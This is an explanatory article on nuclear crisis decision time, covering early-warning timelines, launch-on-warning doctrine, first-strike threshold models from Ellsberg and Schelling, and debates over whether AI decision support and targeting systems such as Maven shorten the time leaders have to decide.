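# Decision time in nuclear crises: "use it or lose it" and the effect of automation

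## From a missile warning to a leader's decision

Decision time in a nuclear crisis, also called the decision window, is the time a national leader has to judge a report of attack and choose a response before it is too late to act. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States. Machines and officers use most of that time to detect, assess and report the threat before the leader decides, and to carry out the order afterward.

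So short a window is worrying because the warning may be false, as some have been, and because a leader who expects a first strike to destroy the country's weapons may want to launch them before anyone has finished checking the warning. Strategists call this pressure "use it or lose it". Computers have done part of the checking since the 1950s, and armed forces are now working out how much more of it to give to newer artificial intelligence (AI). Specialists disagree about whether that will give leaders more time or less.

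Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that carry warnings to a leader and orders to the forces. The first part of NC3 is the early-warning system, made up of the satellites, radars, computers and staff that detect missile launches and judge whether they amount to an attack. The American NC3 is the best publicly documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that it contains 250 separate systems.

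### Minute by minute

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for American land-based missiles who became a persistent critic of their alert status, gives a detailed public timetable in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). It begins with a Russian launch. One minute later, an American infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust of the missile, whose engines burn for four to seven minutes. The United States has six satellites of the current type, and Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, report that the contractor has delayed the first launch of their replacements to 2026. The current satellites send their data at once to several command centres. The two most important here are NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that warns of attack on North America, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs American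 nuclear forces.

Radar provides the second source of warning, after infrared sensors. The main warning radars are in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, and in Blair's timetable they detect the missiles in mid-flight, between minutes 10 and 15. American procedure calls for two sources of information that work on different physical principles. Sun glare can confuse an infrared sensor, for example, but should not affect a radar.

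Officers then have to decide what the sensors have picked up. A 2011 STRATCOM instruction, examined in Hayes (2026), *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, divides this job into three parts: detection (picking out a real launch from noise such as the aurora), discrimination (working out whether it threatens anyone who matters to the United States) and notification (telling the command centres). Under the instruction, staff can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can't reduce it to zero. The United States also trades certainty against time differently for different missiles. Warning of an attack on North America must be "unambiguous", while warning for troops in a regional war puts speed first and accepts more false reports, because flight times are short.

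By minute 4, the warning teams must state whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles are heading for North America. If their confidence is medium or high, staff phone the president and try to get senior advisers onto the call, which takes until about minute 9. The STRATCOM commander then has roughly a minute to describe the threat, the options for responding and their consequences (mainly Russian civilian deaths), and to recommend an option. Some advisers fail to join in time, both in exercises and in real events, and those who do join speak only if the president asks for their views.

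Sources disagree on how much evidence the president has at this point. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes a strict rule under which an alert goes up only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's account, satellite data alone can prompt the call to the president, and the radar results arrive while the president is already deliberating.

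The president decides alone. According to a separate Congressional Research Service primer on launch authority, neither the military nor Congress can overrule a launch order, although officers may question whether it is legal. In Blair's timetable, the president must decide by about minute 17, then prove their identity to the Pentagon with a code. Between minutes 18 and 20, the Pentagon's emergency centre sends out an order about half the length of a tweet. Missile crews check it against their own codes, unlock the missiles and send the launch signal by minute 22. The land-based missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes. The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30.

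In this timetable, American submarines begin firing only at minutes 35 to 40, after the Russian warheads have landed, so the deadline comes from the missiles in silos and the command system.

### How long the window is

The calculation is a subtraction:

**decision window = flight time − time to detect, assess and report − time to send and carry out the order**

The following results combine Blair's times for each step with the Congressional Research Service's estimate that a missile from a submarine close to American shores might arrive in half the time of one from Russia.

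| Minutes | Land-based missile | Nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Detection, assessment, call and briefing | −10 | −10 |
| Order, unlocking and firing of all silos | −10 | −10 |
| Left for the decision | 10, or 7 if the first warheads land at minute 27 | none (5 minutes short) |

Other published estimates for the land-based case differ greatly. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts think the president would have less than 10 minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two to three minutes "at best". Much of the difference can come from when the count starts. In Blair's timeline, radars confirm the attack as late as minute 15 and the president must decide by minute 17, so a president who waits for radar confirmation before deciding may have two minutes. The seven-minute figure applies only if the president is willing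 to deliberate on unconfirmed data.

A much larger figure, at most 18 to 28 minutes, comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear risk. This is the time left before launch if land-based missiles take two minutes to launch and submarine missiles take twelve. It includes detection and assessment, so the president would have less time than this to decide. The two minutes for land-based missiles match what Blair allows for the missile crews alone, excluding the time to send the order and the five-minute salvo.

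In the submarine case, skipping steps can recover a little time. Blair's figures leave about five minutes at best, if the president takes the call at minute 4 on satellite data alone, hears a one-minute briefing without waiting for advisers, and accepts that warheads will start landing just as the first silos fire. The president would then decide without data from the second sensor and without most of the advice.

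A submarine could in principle shorten flight times further by firing its missile on a depressed trajectory, a lower and flatter path than usual. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that the American and ex-Soviet submarine missiles of the day could attack bomber bases this way from up to about 2,000 kilometres, in a time comparable to what land-based missiles need to launch. But such a path reduces accuracy, and they judged that hitting hardened targets would take a new, manoeuvring warhead, so the threat is greater to parked bombers than to silos. No country was known to plan such attacks. The CIA, in *Depressed Trajectories* (1982), thought the Soviet navy unlikely to try them, and expected it to use ordinary trajectories even if its submarines moved closer to the American coast.

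Cruise missiles are harder to detect. Blair thought that stealthy ones fired from submarines off the coast would probably reach their targets undetected, leaving a leader with no warning and no time to decide before the missiles hit.

### The second clock

These short timelines apply only when a large attack is already in the air. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a decision to launch on warning may come down to minutes, while in other scenarios leaders may have days or weeks.

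"Warning" can refer to either a missile detection or a forecast of attack, so people easily confuse the two. The STRATCOM instruction defines strategic warning as notice that hostilities may be imminent, which may arrive minutes, hours, days or longer before they start. The security scholar Herb Lin, one of Hayes's reviewers, objected that this definition conflates a sensor report that missiles are flying with a judgement, mostly from intelligence, that an attack is coming soon. The sensor report leaves minutes or tens of minutes, while the judgement plays out over hours and days at the least.

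The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) calls the need for an immediate launch decision "the exception, not the rule" and says that most scenarios leave time for several people to take part. The Congressional Research Service notes that even in the Cold War, a nuclear exchange might have grown out of a war in Europe or begun with a limited attack, and a president could then have taken longer to decide. A president can also choose to wait, because bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines may well survive an attack.

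A crisis that builds over days can affect what happens in the minutes after a missile warning. In peacetime, an operator in the American regional warning network must take two separate actions to release a missile report, which guards against sending one by mistake. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one action, removing the safeguard when an error would matter most. A long crisis may also help, since a president who has spent a week in crisis meetings probably has advisers close at hand.

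### Striking first, on warning or after impact

A leader can order nuclear use at three points relative to an enemy attack. A pre-emptive strike comes before the enemy has fired, because the leader believes an attack is imminent. Launch on warning comes after an enemy launch has been reported but before any warhead lands. Retaliation after impact comes after the warheads explode. Only launch on warning must fit within the window worked out above. Retaliation after impact has no such deadline, provided that weapons, leaders and communications survive.

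American officials speak of "launch under attack", which Lewis defines as this report defines launch on warning, but the Canadian Pugwash Group, a disarmament organisation, treats the two as distinct. Insiders have disagreed about the option for decades. The National Security Archive (2019) records that the physicist and government adviser Richard Garwin saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a Reagan administration official, attacked it in the press. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) called for the United States to give up first use and launch on warning and to build a command system that could reliably retaliate after an attack.

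The United States keeps launch on warning as an option but does not require a president to use it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' summary, the Biden administration's 2022 policy was that presidents do not need to rely on launch on warning because American forces can withstand a first attack.

Russia's position is less clear. An older Federation of American Scientists page, *Strategic Command and Control*, states that the Soviet Union built its command system around launch on warning, that Russia kept the posture, and that the system aims to obtain permission to fire within 10 minutes. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, from the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces project, also describes a launch-on-warning "counterstrike" as the main option in Soviet and then Russian doctrine. It adds that Russian doctrine allows for a first strike, for example after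 an attack on key parts of the early-warning system. But a later post from the same project (2019) questions whether the Soviet Union ever depended on launching before impact. It argues that Soviet commanders could not count on two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, so they had to design a system that would work even if the leadership had no time to decide before the first warheads arrived. This argument carries weight because it rests on what the equipment could do, whereas a doctrine can include an option that the sensors barely support.

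China has pledged to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, while Russia and the United States reserve the right to use them first, as the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI notes. A no-first-use pledge does not by itself rule out launch on warning, since the enemy's missiles would already be in flight.

*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) reports that Pakistan's strategic forces command does not control nuclear warheads in peacetime. A former official of the body that runs the arsenal suggested that the rules for using the warheads are stricter than the rules for moving them. A country with this arrangement cannot fire within minutes of a surprise warning because it must first release the warheads, which is a slower decision. If it releases them during a crisis, its leaders could then have only minutes to respond to a warning, and missiles between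 India and Pakistan have a short distance to travel.

### Who may give the order

Lewis and Tertrais compared the rules in all nine nuclear-armed states. "Probably" marks the entries that they hedge.

| State | Who may authorise use | Collective deliberation? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | President | No |
| Russia | President | No |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | No |
| France | President | No |
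| China | Central Military Commission, under the president | Probably |
| Israel | Prime minister | Probably not |
| India | Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, under the prime minister | Probably |
| Pakistan | Employment Control Committee of the National Command Authority | Probably |
| North Korea | Supreme leader | No |

The people who may legally order a launch cannot physically carry one out. Nearly all these states say that at least two people must act together at certain points in the chain. In Russia, the military may not need a leader's order. The older Federation of American Scientists page states that the General Staff holds the launch codes and could fire without political permission. Britain's letters of last resort tell submarine commanders what to do if the government is gone.

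Lewis and Tertrais found little evidence that adversaries regard the more collective systems as less credible. They suggest that every nuclear-armed state might build some deliberation into its launch decisions, because a fully disarming surprise attack is unlikely for most of them. But a committee takes time to gather, and Blair's timetable leaves no time for that.

### Where machines already do the work

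Automation began at the warning stage. In the late 1950s, the American air-defence network SAGE used one of the first computer networks to link warning stations to the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Today, according to Saltini and colleagues, software compares sensor data with preset thresholds and generates an alert when a heat signature or flight path crosses them. It calculates each missile's trajectory, likely target and time to impact. Other programs track the readiness of the nuclear forces, lay out response options for commanders and compose the launch message once a human has decided. People verify the results and make the decision, but they do not have time to redo the calculations.

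Most of this is old-fashioned programming that follows fixed rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists, finds that AI is already used in early warning. Shanahan, writing three months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. These findings appear to conflict because the workshop counted rule-based data fusion as AI, while Shanahan was concerned with newer systems that learn from data. According to the workshop report, the United States was likely exploring machine learning for these tasks, but it was unclear whether the country was considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

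Saltini and colleagues go further and call it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI has begun, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. That is weak evidence, since testing a language model in a laboratory is very different from connecting one to a warning radar. They expect AI to be used first in warning, to combine sensor data faster and weed out false alarms, and in decision-support systems, the software that sorts information, predicts events or recommends actions for a human who decides. Targeting would come second, with AI revising strike options as new intelligence arrives. The workshop participants rated combining early-warning data as a low-stakes use, along with maintenance. They rated planning, targeting and decision support as riskier, because good data are scarce for these uses and people have less chance to check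 the output.

By 2026 the pace looked slower than these expectations. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts of military AI, told War on the Rocks that year that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work, though some work continued, such as AI for the cybersecurity of NC3. One reason is that much of the American system is too old to run current AI. The Congressional Budget Office expects sustaining and modernising it to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

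American policy also keeps the final decision with people. In February 2026 a defence official repeated to The Washington Post that a human remains "in the loop" on every decision to use nuclear weapons, as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*. According to SIPRI, just over half of the nuclear-armed states have explicitly pledged human control. These pledges cover the decision itself but leave room for AI in the ten minutes before it, when software and officers determine what the leader will hear. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making".

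## Why the fear of losing weapons creates pressure to use them first

A leader who would always prefer peace to nuclear war may still start one if the enemy seems likely to start it otherwise. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, notes that this can happen even when the enemy is sure to retaliate with terrible destruction. If war seems likely enough and striking first offers some advantage, a first strike may look like "the least of evils". This is the reasoning behind "use it or lose it", and American strategists worked out its arithmetic around 1960.

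### The first-strike threshold

Take a leader who can either strike now or wait. F is the cost of a war in which the leader strikes first, and W is the cost of a war in which the enemy does. Peace costs nothing, so a leader who waits out a false fear loses nothing. W is usually larger than F, because an enemy's first strike would destroy weapons that the leader could have used, while the leader's own first strike would destroy some of the weapons aimed at the leader's country. If p is the probability that the enemy will attack, striking costs F for certain and waiting costs W with probability p:

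**striking first looks better if p × W > F, that is, if p > F/W**

If F = 70 and W = 100, on any scale of harm, the threshold is 70%. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 60% expects 60 units of harm from waiting and 70 from striking, and so waits. If the leader puts the chance at 80%, the expected harm from waiting rises to 80, and the leader strikes.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) and showed how it depends on the weapons each side owns. If American forces were easy to destroy, a Soviet first strike would spare the Soviet Union much damage, so its critical risk would be low. Soviet leaders might then rationally attack on the kind of very ambiguous evidence that any warning system occasionally produces.

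Survivable weapons narrow the gap between F and W. When the enemy's weapons can survive a first strike, striking first no longer prevents retaliation, so F rises. W falls when the leader's own weapons can survive, because an enemy first strike no longer destroys the arsenal. With F at 95 and W at 100, the threshold is 0.95. When F and W are equal, a leader gains nothing by striking first, even if an attack is certain.

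Adding weapons can therefore make a country less safe. Ellsberg's example was a plan to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. Soviet forces could easily destroy the missiles in a first strike, so the missiles would hardly change F for Soviet leaders. But they would do great damage if the United States fired first, so they would raise W. If W rose from 100 to 140 and F stayed at 70, the Soviet threshold would fall from 0.70 to 0.50. The American threshold would fall too, because the United States would gain more from striking first, and Soviet leaders could see that it had fallen.

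A survivable enemy force removes ambition as a motive for striking first more easily than it removes fear. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper mainly about the race to build human-level AI, includes a formula for how large a prize would justify a nuclear first strike. Leaving aside a fixed loss, the prize must exceed D × (1 − π)/π, where D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance of disarming the enemy. The prize must therefore exceed the damage if that chance is 50%, and nine times the damage if it is 10%. A leader who fears an attack needs no prize to justify striking first, because the alternative they expect is a worse war, not peace.

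### What time to check is worth

Most leaders would have a third choice, which is to check whether an attack is real before deciding. Suppose a check always reveals the truth, but a real attack has a 1-in-10 chance of landing before the answer arrives. If there is no attack, the leader does nothing and loses nothing. If there is one, the leader strikes first in nine cases out of ten, with a loss of 70, and is struck first in the tenth, with a loss of 100, for an average loss of 73. At a 0.75 probability of attack, the three choices compare as follows.

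| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check, then decide | 0.75 × 73 | about 55 |
| Strike at once | 70 | 70 |
| Wait without checking | 0.75 × 100 | 75 |

This leader would strike without the check, but with it holds fire and expects to save about 15. The gain comes from the one case in four in which the fear is false and the check prevents a needless war. It now makes sense to strike immediately only if the probability of attack exceeds 70/73, or about 0.96.

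In general, if r is the chance that a real attack lands before the check finishes, the threshold for striking at once is F/(F + r(W − F)). Shortening the decision window raises r.

| Chance that a real attack lands first (r) | Threshold for striking at once |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 1 (no time to check) | 0.70 |

In the bottom row the check is worthless, so the leader who puts the chance of attack at 0.75 again chooses to strike, with an expected loss of 70 compared with 75 for waiting. Under Blair's timetable, the check is nearly worthless when the missile comes from a nearby submarine.

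Having less time can't lower the threshold below F/W. A leader who thinks an attack is 60% likely does better to wait even with no time to check, so a short window is dangerous mainly when the leader already thinks an attack is likely. If the leader puts the probability at 75%, checking remains the better choice until the chance of being too late reaches about 78%. At 95%, checking stops being worthwhile once that chance passes about 12%, so losing a minute or two could change the decision. A real check would also be fallible, which lowers its value in every row.

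Survivable weapons reduce the pressure to strike first, much as extra time does. With F at 95 and W at 100, the threshold is 0.95 even if there is no time to check. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that if striking an hour sooner brings no advantage and striking an hour later does no harm, a government can wait for better evidence. His example was keeping some bombers in the air at all times. This might cause more bomber accidents, but it would make an accident less likely to start a war, since the United States could wait to find out what had happened. Soviet leaders would know this and could be calmer too.

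### How each side's fear feeds the other's

In a crisis, the probability of attack changes with what the enemy fears. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980) illustrates this with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because the other might, and each knows that the other is thinking the same way. This is the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the RAND paper behind the book's chapter, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could fall victim to this logic.

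His first answer was that the two sides' fears do not build up gradually. He gave each side a known probability of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality or by mistake. Peace was worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being the victim of a surprise attack −0.5. With these values, a rational side attacks if the other's probability of attacking is above 0.5. If both sides have a 0.2 chance of attacking irrationally, each expects 0.64 from restraint and 0.4 from attacking, so both hold back. If one side's chance rises to 0.8, the other expects −0.14 from restraint and 0.1 from attacking, so it attacks. The first side foresees this and attacks as well. The danger of war therefore either stays where it started or jumps to certainty. Rational players who know each other's position have no reason to worry about what "he thinks we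 think".

A gradual spiral requires each side to become more likely to attack as its fear grows. Nervousness has this effect on the householder and the burglar, and Schelling showed that a warning system can have it on a perfectly rational government. Any such system can miss real attacks or report false ones, and for a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A frightened government will accept weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake and gives the other side good reason to be more afraid. American site commanders make this kind of adjustment when, in a crisis, they drop one of the two steps for releasing a missile report.

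Suppose each side starts with a 10% chance of attacking and adds to it some multiple of its estimate of the chance that the other side will attack. The table shows two cases, rounded to whole percentages.

| Round | Each adds half of the other's chance | Each adds 1.2 times the other's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 22% |
| 3 | 18% | 36% |
| 4 | 19% | 54% |
| 5 | 19% | 74% |
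| 6 | 20% | 99% |

In the left-hand case, the fear levels off at 20%. In the right-hand case, it passes the 0.70 threshold in the fifth round, and a deliberate strike starts to look better than waiting. Under Schelling's rule, the spiral settles if the product of the two reactions is less than 1. The product is 0.25 in the left-hand case and 1.44 in the right-hand case.

Because the rule uses the product of the two sides' reactions, a government that reacts weakly can offset one that reacts strongly. If one side reacts at 1.2 and the other at 0.5, the chances settle at 55% and about 38%, both below the threshold. But a spiral can also settle above the threshold. If both sides react at 0.87, the chances settle at about 77%, and each side then has reason to strike.

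Schelling also found that when each government sets its warning system separately for its own protection, both sides end up worse off than they need to be. If the two sides were alike and had to have identical systems, they would do best to have none, provided that both preferred peace to a successful surprise attack. Neither government was likely to agree to that, partly because it could not see how much evidence the other would demand in an emergency. A more practical suggestion was that the richer side might pay to improve the other's warning system. But some technical improvements could still lead both sides to choose settings that produce more false alarms.

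### What crisis stability means

In these terms, a crisis is stable if each side's estimate of the chance of attack stays below its own threshold, even after the sides react to each other. Ellsberg treated the difference between the value of waiting and the value of striking as a safety margin. Only a wide margin can absorb a false alarm, a lost battle or a sudden change of mood.

SIPRI uses the broader term "strategic stability", which usually means that no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) sets a stricter test, requiring that neither superpower perceive the other as motivated to strike first. This test fits the spiral better because a government reacts to the motives it sees in its enemy, whether or not they are real. Powell identified games that remain completely stable despite an advantage in going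 first, so such an advantage is not enough to make a crisis unstable.

Schelling judged the weapons themselves by whether either side could destroy the other's ability to strike back. He concluded that larger equal arsenals are safer from a disarming strike than smaller ones, which is awkward for disarmament. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. The attacker needs just over 200 missiles against 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. Kent and colleagues similarly found that cutting the superpowers' forces would by itself do little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapon and how they were based mattered more than the total. Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that a nationwide missile defence built in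 competition with the other side's missiles generally erodes stability. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike, which lowers F.

Governments sometimes want less stability than they could have. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, presents a model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely, presumably because any fighting becomes too dangerous to begin. Schelling himself also recommended using nuclear risk to put pressure on an enemy, a tension that Gavin (2026) explores in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling advised President Kennedy that the purpose of any nuclear use should be to bargain and to raise the enemy's sense of risk, and that destroying targets should be incidental. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon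 official, saw the flaw in this advice. If one side used three weapons, the other might use six and the first would answer with twelve, until one of them decided to gain the advantage by launching a full first strike. In the model's terms, every warning shot raises the other side's estimate of p.

### The same calculation for launch on warning

Schelling also stated the threshold as odds. A leader should strike only if the odds of an attack exceed the loss from wrongly striking divided by the loss from wrongly waiting. In the pre-emptive case, the loss from wrongly striking is 70 and the extra loss from wrongly waiting is 30, so the odds must be better than 70 to 30, which is the same probability of 0.70.

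Launch on warning changes the second figure. Once enemy missiles are in the air, firing back can save the weapons they would have destroyed and hit those the enemy has not yet fired, but it can't stop the missiles already launched. Suppose that launching in time reduces the loss from a real attack from 100 to 90. If the alarm is false, the launch is an unprovoked first strike, and the loss is still 70. Launching is then justified only if the odds that the attack is real are better than 70 to 10, a probability of 0.875. If there is the option of a check that carries the same 1-in-10 risk of delaying the launch until too late, the threshold for launching without it rises to about 0.99.

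On these figures, a leader needs stronger evidence to launch on warning than to pre-empt. The leader may have that evidence, since launch on warning relies on a sensor report rather than a forecast of attack. How much an alarm should raise the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack depends on how often such alarms are true. The chance of acting too late may stay low for days while a leader considers pre-emption, but after a missile warning it climbs from near zero to certainty within minutes. The leader then faces what Schelling called an "awful choice" between starting a war on a false alarm and risking the loss of the means to retaliate.

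A short window for launch on warning can also increase the pressure to pre-empt. Davis (1989), in the RAND report *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, observed that war plans requiring the prompt destruction of enemy weapons and leaders were easiest to carry out in a first strike. Launching under attack might also achieve this, but many people doubted it would work, given the problems with warning and decision time. A commander who shares those doubts has a reason to recommend striking first.

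### How well the assumptions hold

Nobody can measure F, W or p, and the threshold is sensitive to them. Lowering F by 10 and raising W by 10 moves it from 0.70 to 0.55, and the opposite changes move it to 0.89. Davis described the disadvantage of going second as essentially qualitative and dependent on values. It could mean a lower chance of national survival, less power to force the enemy to end the war, or less certainty of destroying the enemy, and leaders might disagree about which of these matters.

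Leaders might also not calculate. Davis invented scenarios that led to a first strike, compared them with research on errors in reasoning, and arranged the possible motives in a diagram. Most of the motives involved desperation and fatalism, in which a leader feels more compelled than tempted to act. Someone in that state may fix on the worst outcome of waiting and the best outcome of striking, which amounts to raising W and lowering F. Imagined scenarios can show only that such decisions are plausible, and Davis acknowledged that nobody could validate such models empirically. He also saw reasons for optimism, because political leaders seldom defer to technical military calculations and many seek a range of advice.

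Ellsberg pointed out that in a serious crisis, the outcome may look bad even without nuclear war, for example to a government that is losing a conventional war or facing an uprising. Waiting out a false fear may then still end in a loss. If that loss is 40 rather than zero, the threshold becomes (70 − 40)/(100 − 40), or 0.50. A leader who expects little from peace therefore needs much less evidence of an attack before striking first.

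Moral considerations, by contrast, discourage a first strike. The basic model assigns the same loss of 70 to a war started by mistake as to one that was coming anyway, but the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs of Nuclear War* (2014) describes pre-emption on an inaccurate warning as "both aggressive and catastrophic". If a leader counts the people killed needlessly as a further loss of 100, the threshold for striking first rises from 0.70 to 0.85. A leader who refuses on principle to start a nuclear war has no threshold. Schelling quoted General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime atomic bomb project, as saying that American reluctance to strike first was a military disadvantage but also helped to prevent a war, because it made the Soviet Union less likely to attack.

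The most important assumption is that F can be much lower than W. For the superpowers, this stopped being plausible fairly early. A secret American committee, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, estimated the results of a nuclear war each year. Its 1958 study estimated that a Soviet attack would kill 50 million Americans but leave the balance of strength in America's favor. By 1963 the committee could find no way for either country to avoid very severe damage, even if the United States launched first. Kent, in *Thinking About America's Defense*, recounts a study from the same decade which found that whatever a country spent on limiting damage, an enemy could overcome it for less money with a larger attack. In 1989 Davis still judged that even a first strike could not limit the damage enough for national survival. If so, most of what a country would lose by going second it would also lose by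 going first, and the threshold for such countries is close to 1. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, note that the threat of mutual destruction led both superpowers to give pre-emption a smaller place in their war plans, and states have rarely pre-empted.

This evidence comes from two countries with thousands of weapons. By Schelling's missile arithmetic, a small arsenal at known sites is much easier to destroy, so an attacker might hope for a much lower F and the defender has more reason to fear losing everything. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) likewise treats both the incentive to use nuclear weapons first and leaders' ability to control escalation as varying from one crisis to another. Horowitz and colleagues expect governments that doubt their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept risky automation. AI could give more governments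 cause for doubt by making hidden weapons easier to find, but this is disputed.

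## The view that automation shortens the time to decide

Many specialists expect software that combines sensor data in seconds to leave leaders less time to think, although faster analysis ought to leave them more. In SIPRI's 2025 study of military AI and nuclear escalation, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer warn that this could happen even if armed forces keep AI out of their nuclear systems, because faster conventional forces would push leaders to react faster too. They cite a 2022 article by James Johnson that proposed a new model of inadvertent escalation, in which a state moves towards nuclear war through actions it did not expect to have that effect. In *AI Is Raising Nuclear Risks in South Asia* (2026), Saima Afzal, a researcher on South Asian security, argues that the most dangerous period in a future crisis between India and Pakistan may be the minutes before the first strike,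 and that AI is beginning to shorten them.

Automation could shorten the time to decide by bringing ambiguous signs of attack to leaders sooner, or by speeding up a conventional war between nuclear-armed states. It could also make hidden weapons easier to find, so that their owners fear losing them.

### Earlier signs of attack

In a crisis, each government watches for signs that the other is getting ready to fight, such as missile launchers leaving their garrison. The move could be preparation for an attack, a precaution against one, or an exercise. An analyst who spots it in a satellite picture a day later may know which, because the launchers have returned. If software flags it within minutes, the government has to choose a response before it knows what the move means.

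If the government responds by sending out its own launchers, the enemy's software may flag them just as quickly. Each round of Schelling's spiral of fear would then take less time. In the earlier example of an unstable spiral, the estimated chance of attack passed the 70% threshold for a first strike in the fifth round. Diplomats would have about five days to intervene if each round took a day, but only about five hours if each took an hour.

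SIPRI notes that software may excel at predicting where a ballistic missile will land, which is a matter of physics, but may fail when it has to infer intentions from actions. Judging why launchers have left a garrison requires that kind of inference. Afzal adds that analysts now start from a screen on which software has already flagged unusual patterns and ranked the likely threats, rather than from raw images. Under time pressure, they tend to treat the software's output as a conclusion. Afzal calls this "algorithmic confidence", which is closely related to automation bias.

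A good prediction record can also mislead. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that software from the American company Rhombus Power made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and that 25,000 of them (78%) were accurate. Suppose a warning system is right 78% of the time, whether or not an attack is coming, and an attack is coming on 1 in 100 crisis days. Over 10,000 crisis days, the system would correctly flag 78 attacks and wrongly flag 2,178 quiet days, so only about 3% of its alerts would be real. But a leader who took an alert to mean a 78% chance of attack would be above the 70% threshold for striking first.

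Early detection can also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials told Politico that their software had helped defuse a flare-up between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear escalation, though it might have looked like it. This is a company's account of its own product, but Afzal's evidence for the opposite effect is no firmer. Afzal writes that in at least one phase of the May 2025 conflict, rapid detection set off faster alert cycles and left less time between seeing an event and responding to it. Afzal does not identify the phase or say how much time either government lost, and accepts that political control held throughout.

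### Conventional war at machine speed

There is more evidence that automation speeds up conventional war, most of it from the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. American forces chose many of their targets with the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system works. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and other intelligence on a single map. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each likely target. An operator checks the label, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. Klare's *AI Plays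 Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that adding Anthropic's language model Claude in late 2024 allowed commanders to generate and rank target lists. After a strike, the combined system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. CSIS does not say which earlier campaign it means. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) quotes a more modest comparison from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who said the assault was nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003.

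The pace fell after the first day. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Klare reports a White House tally of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Planners had presumably prepared the target list for the opening attack in advance, so the later rate is a better guide to what Maven can sustain. Maven's contribution to that rate is still uncertain, because the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance.

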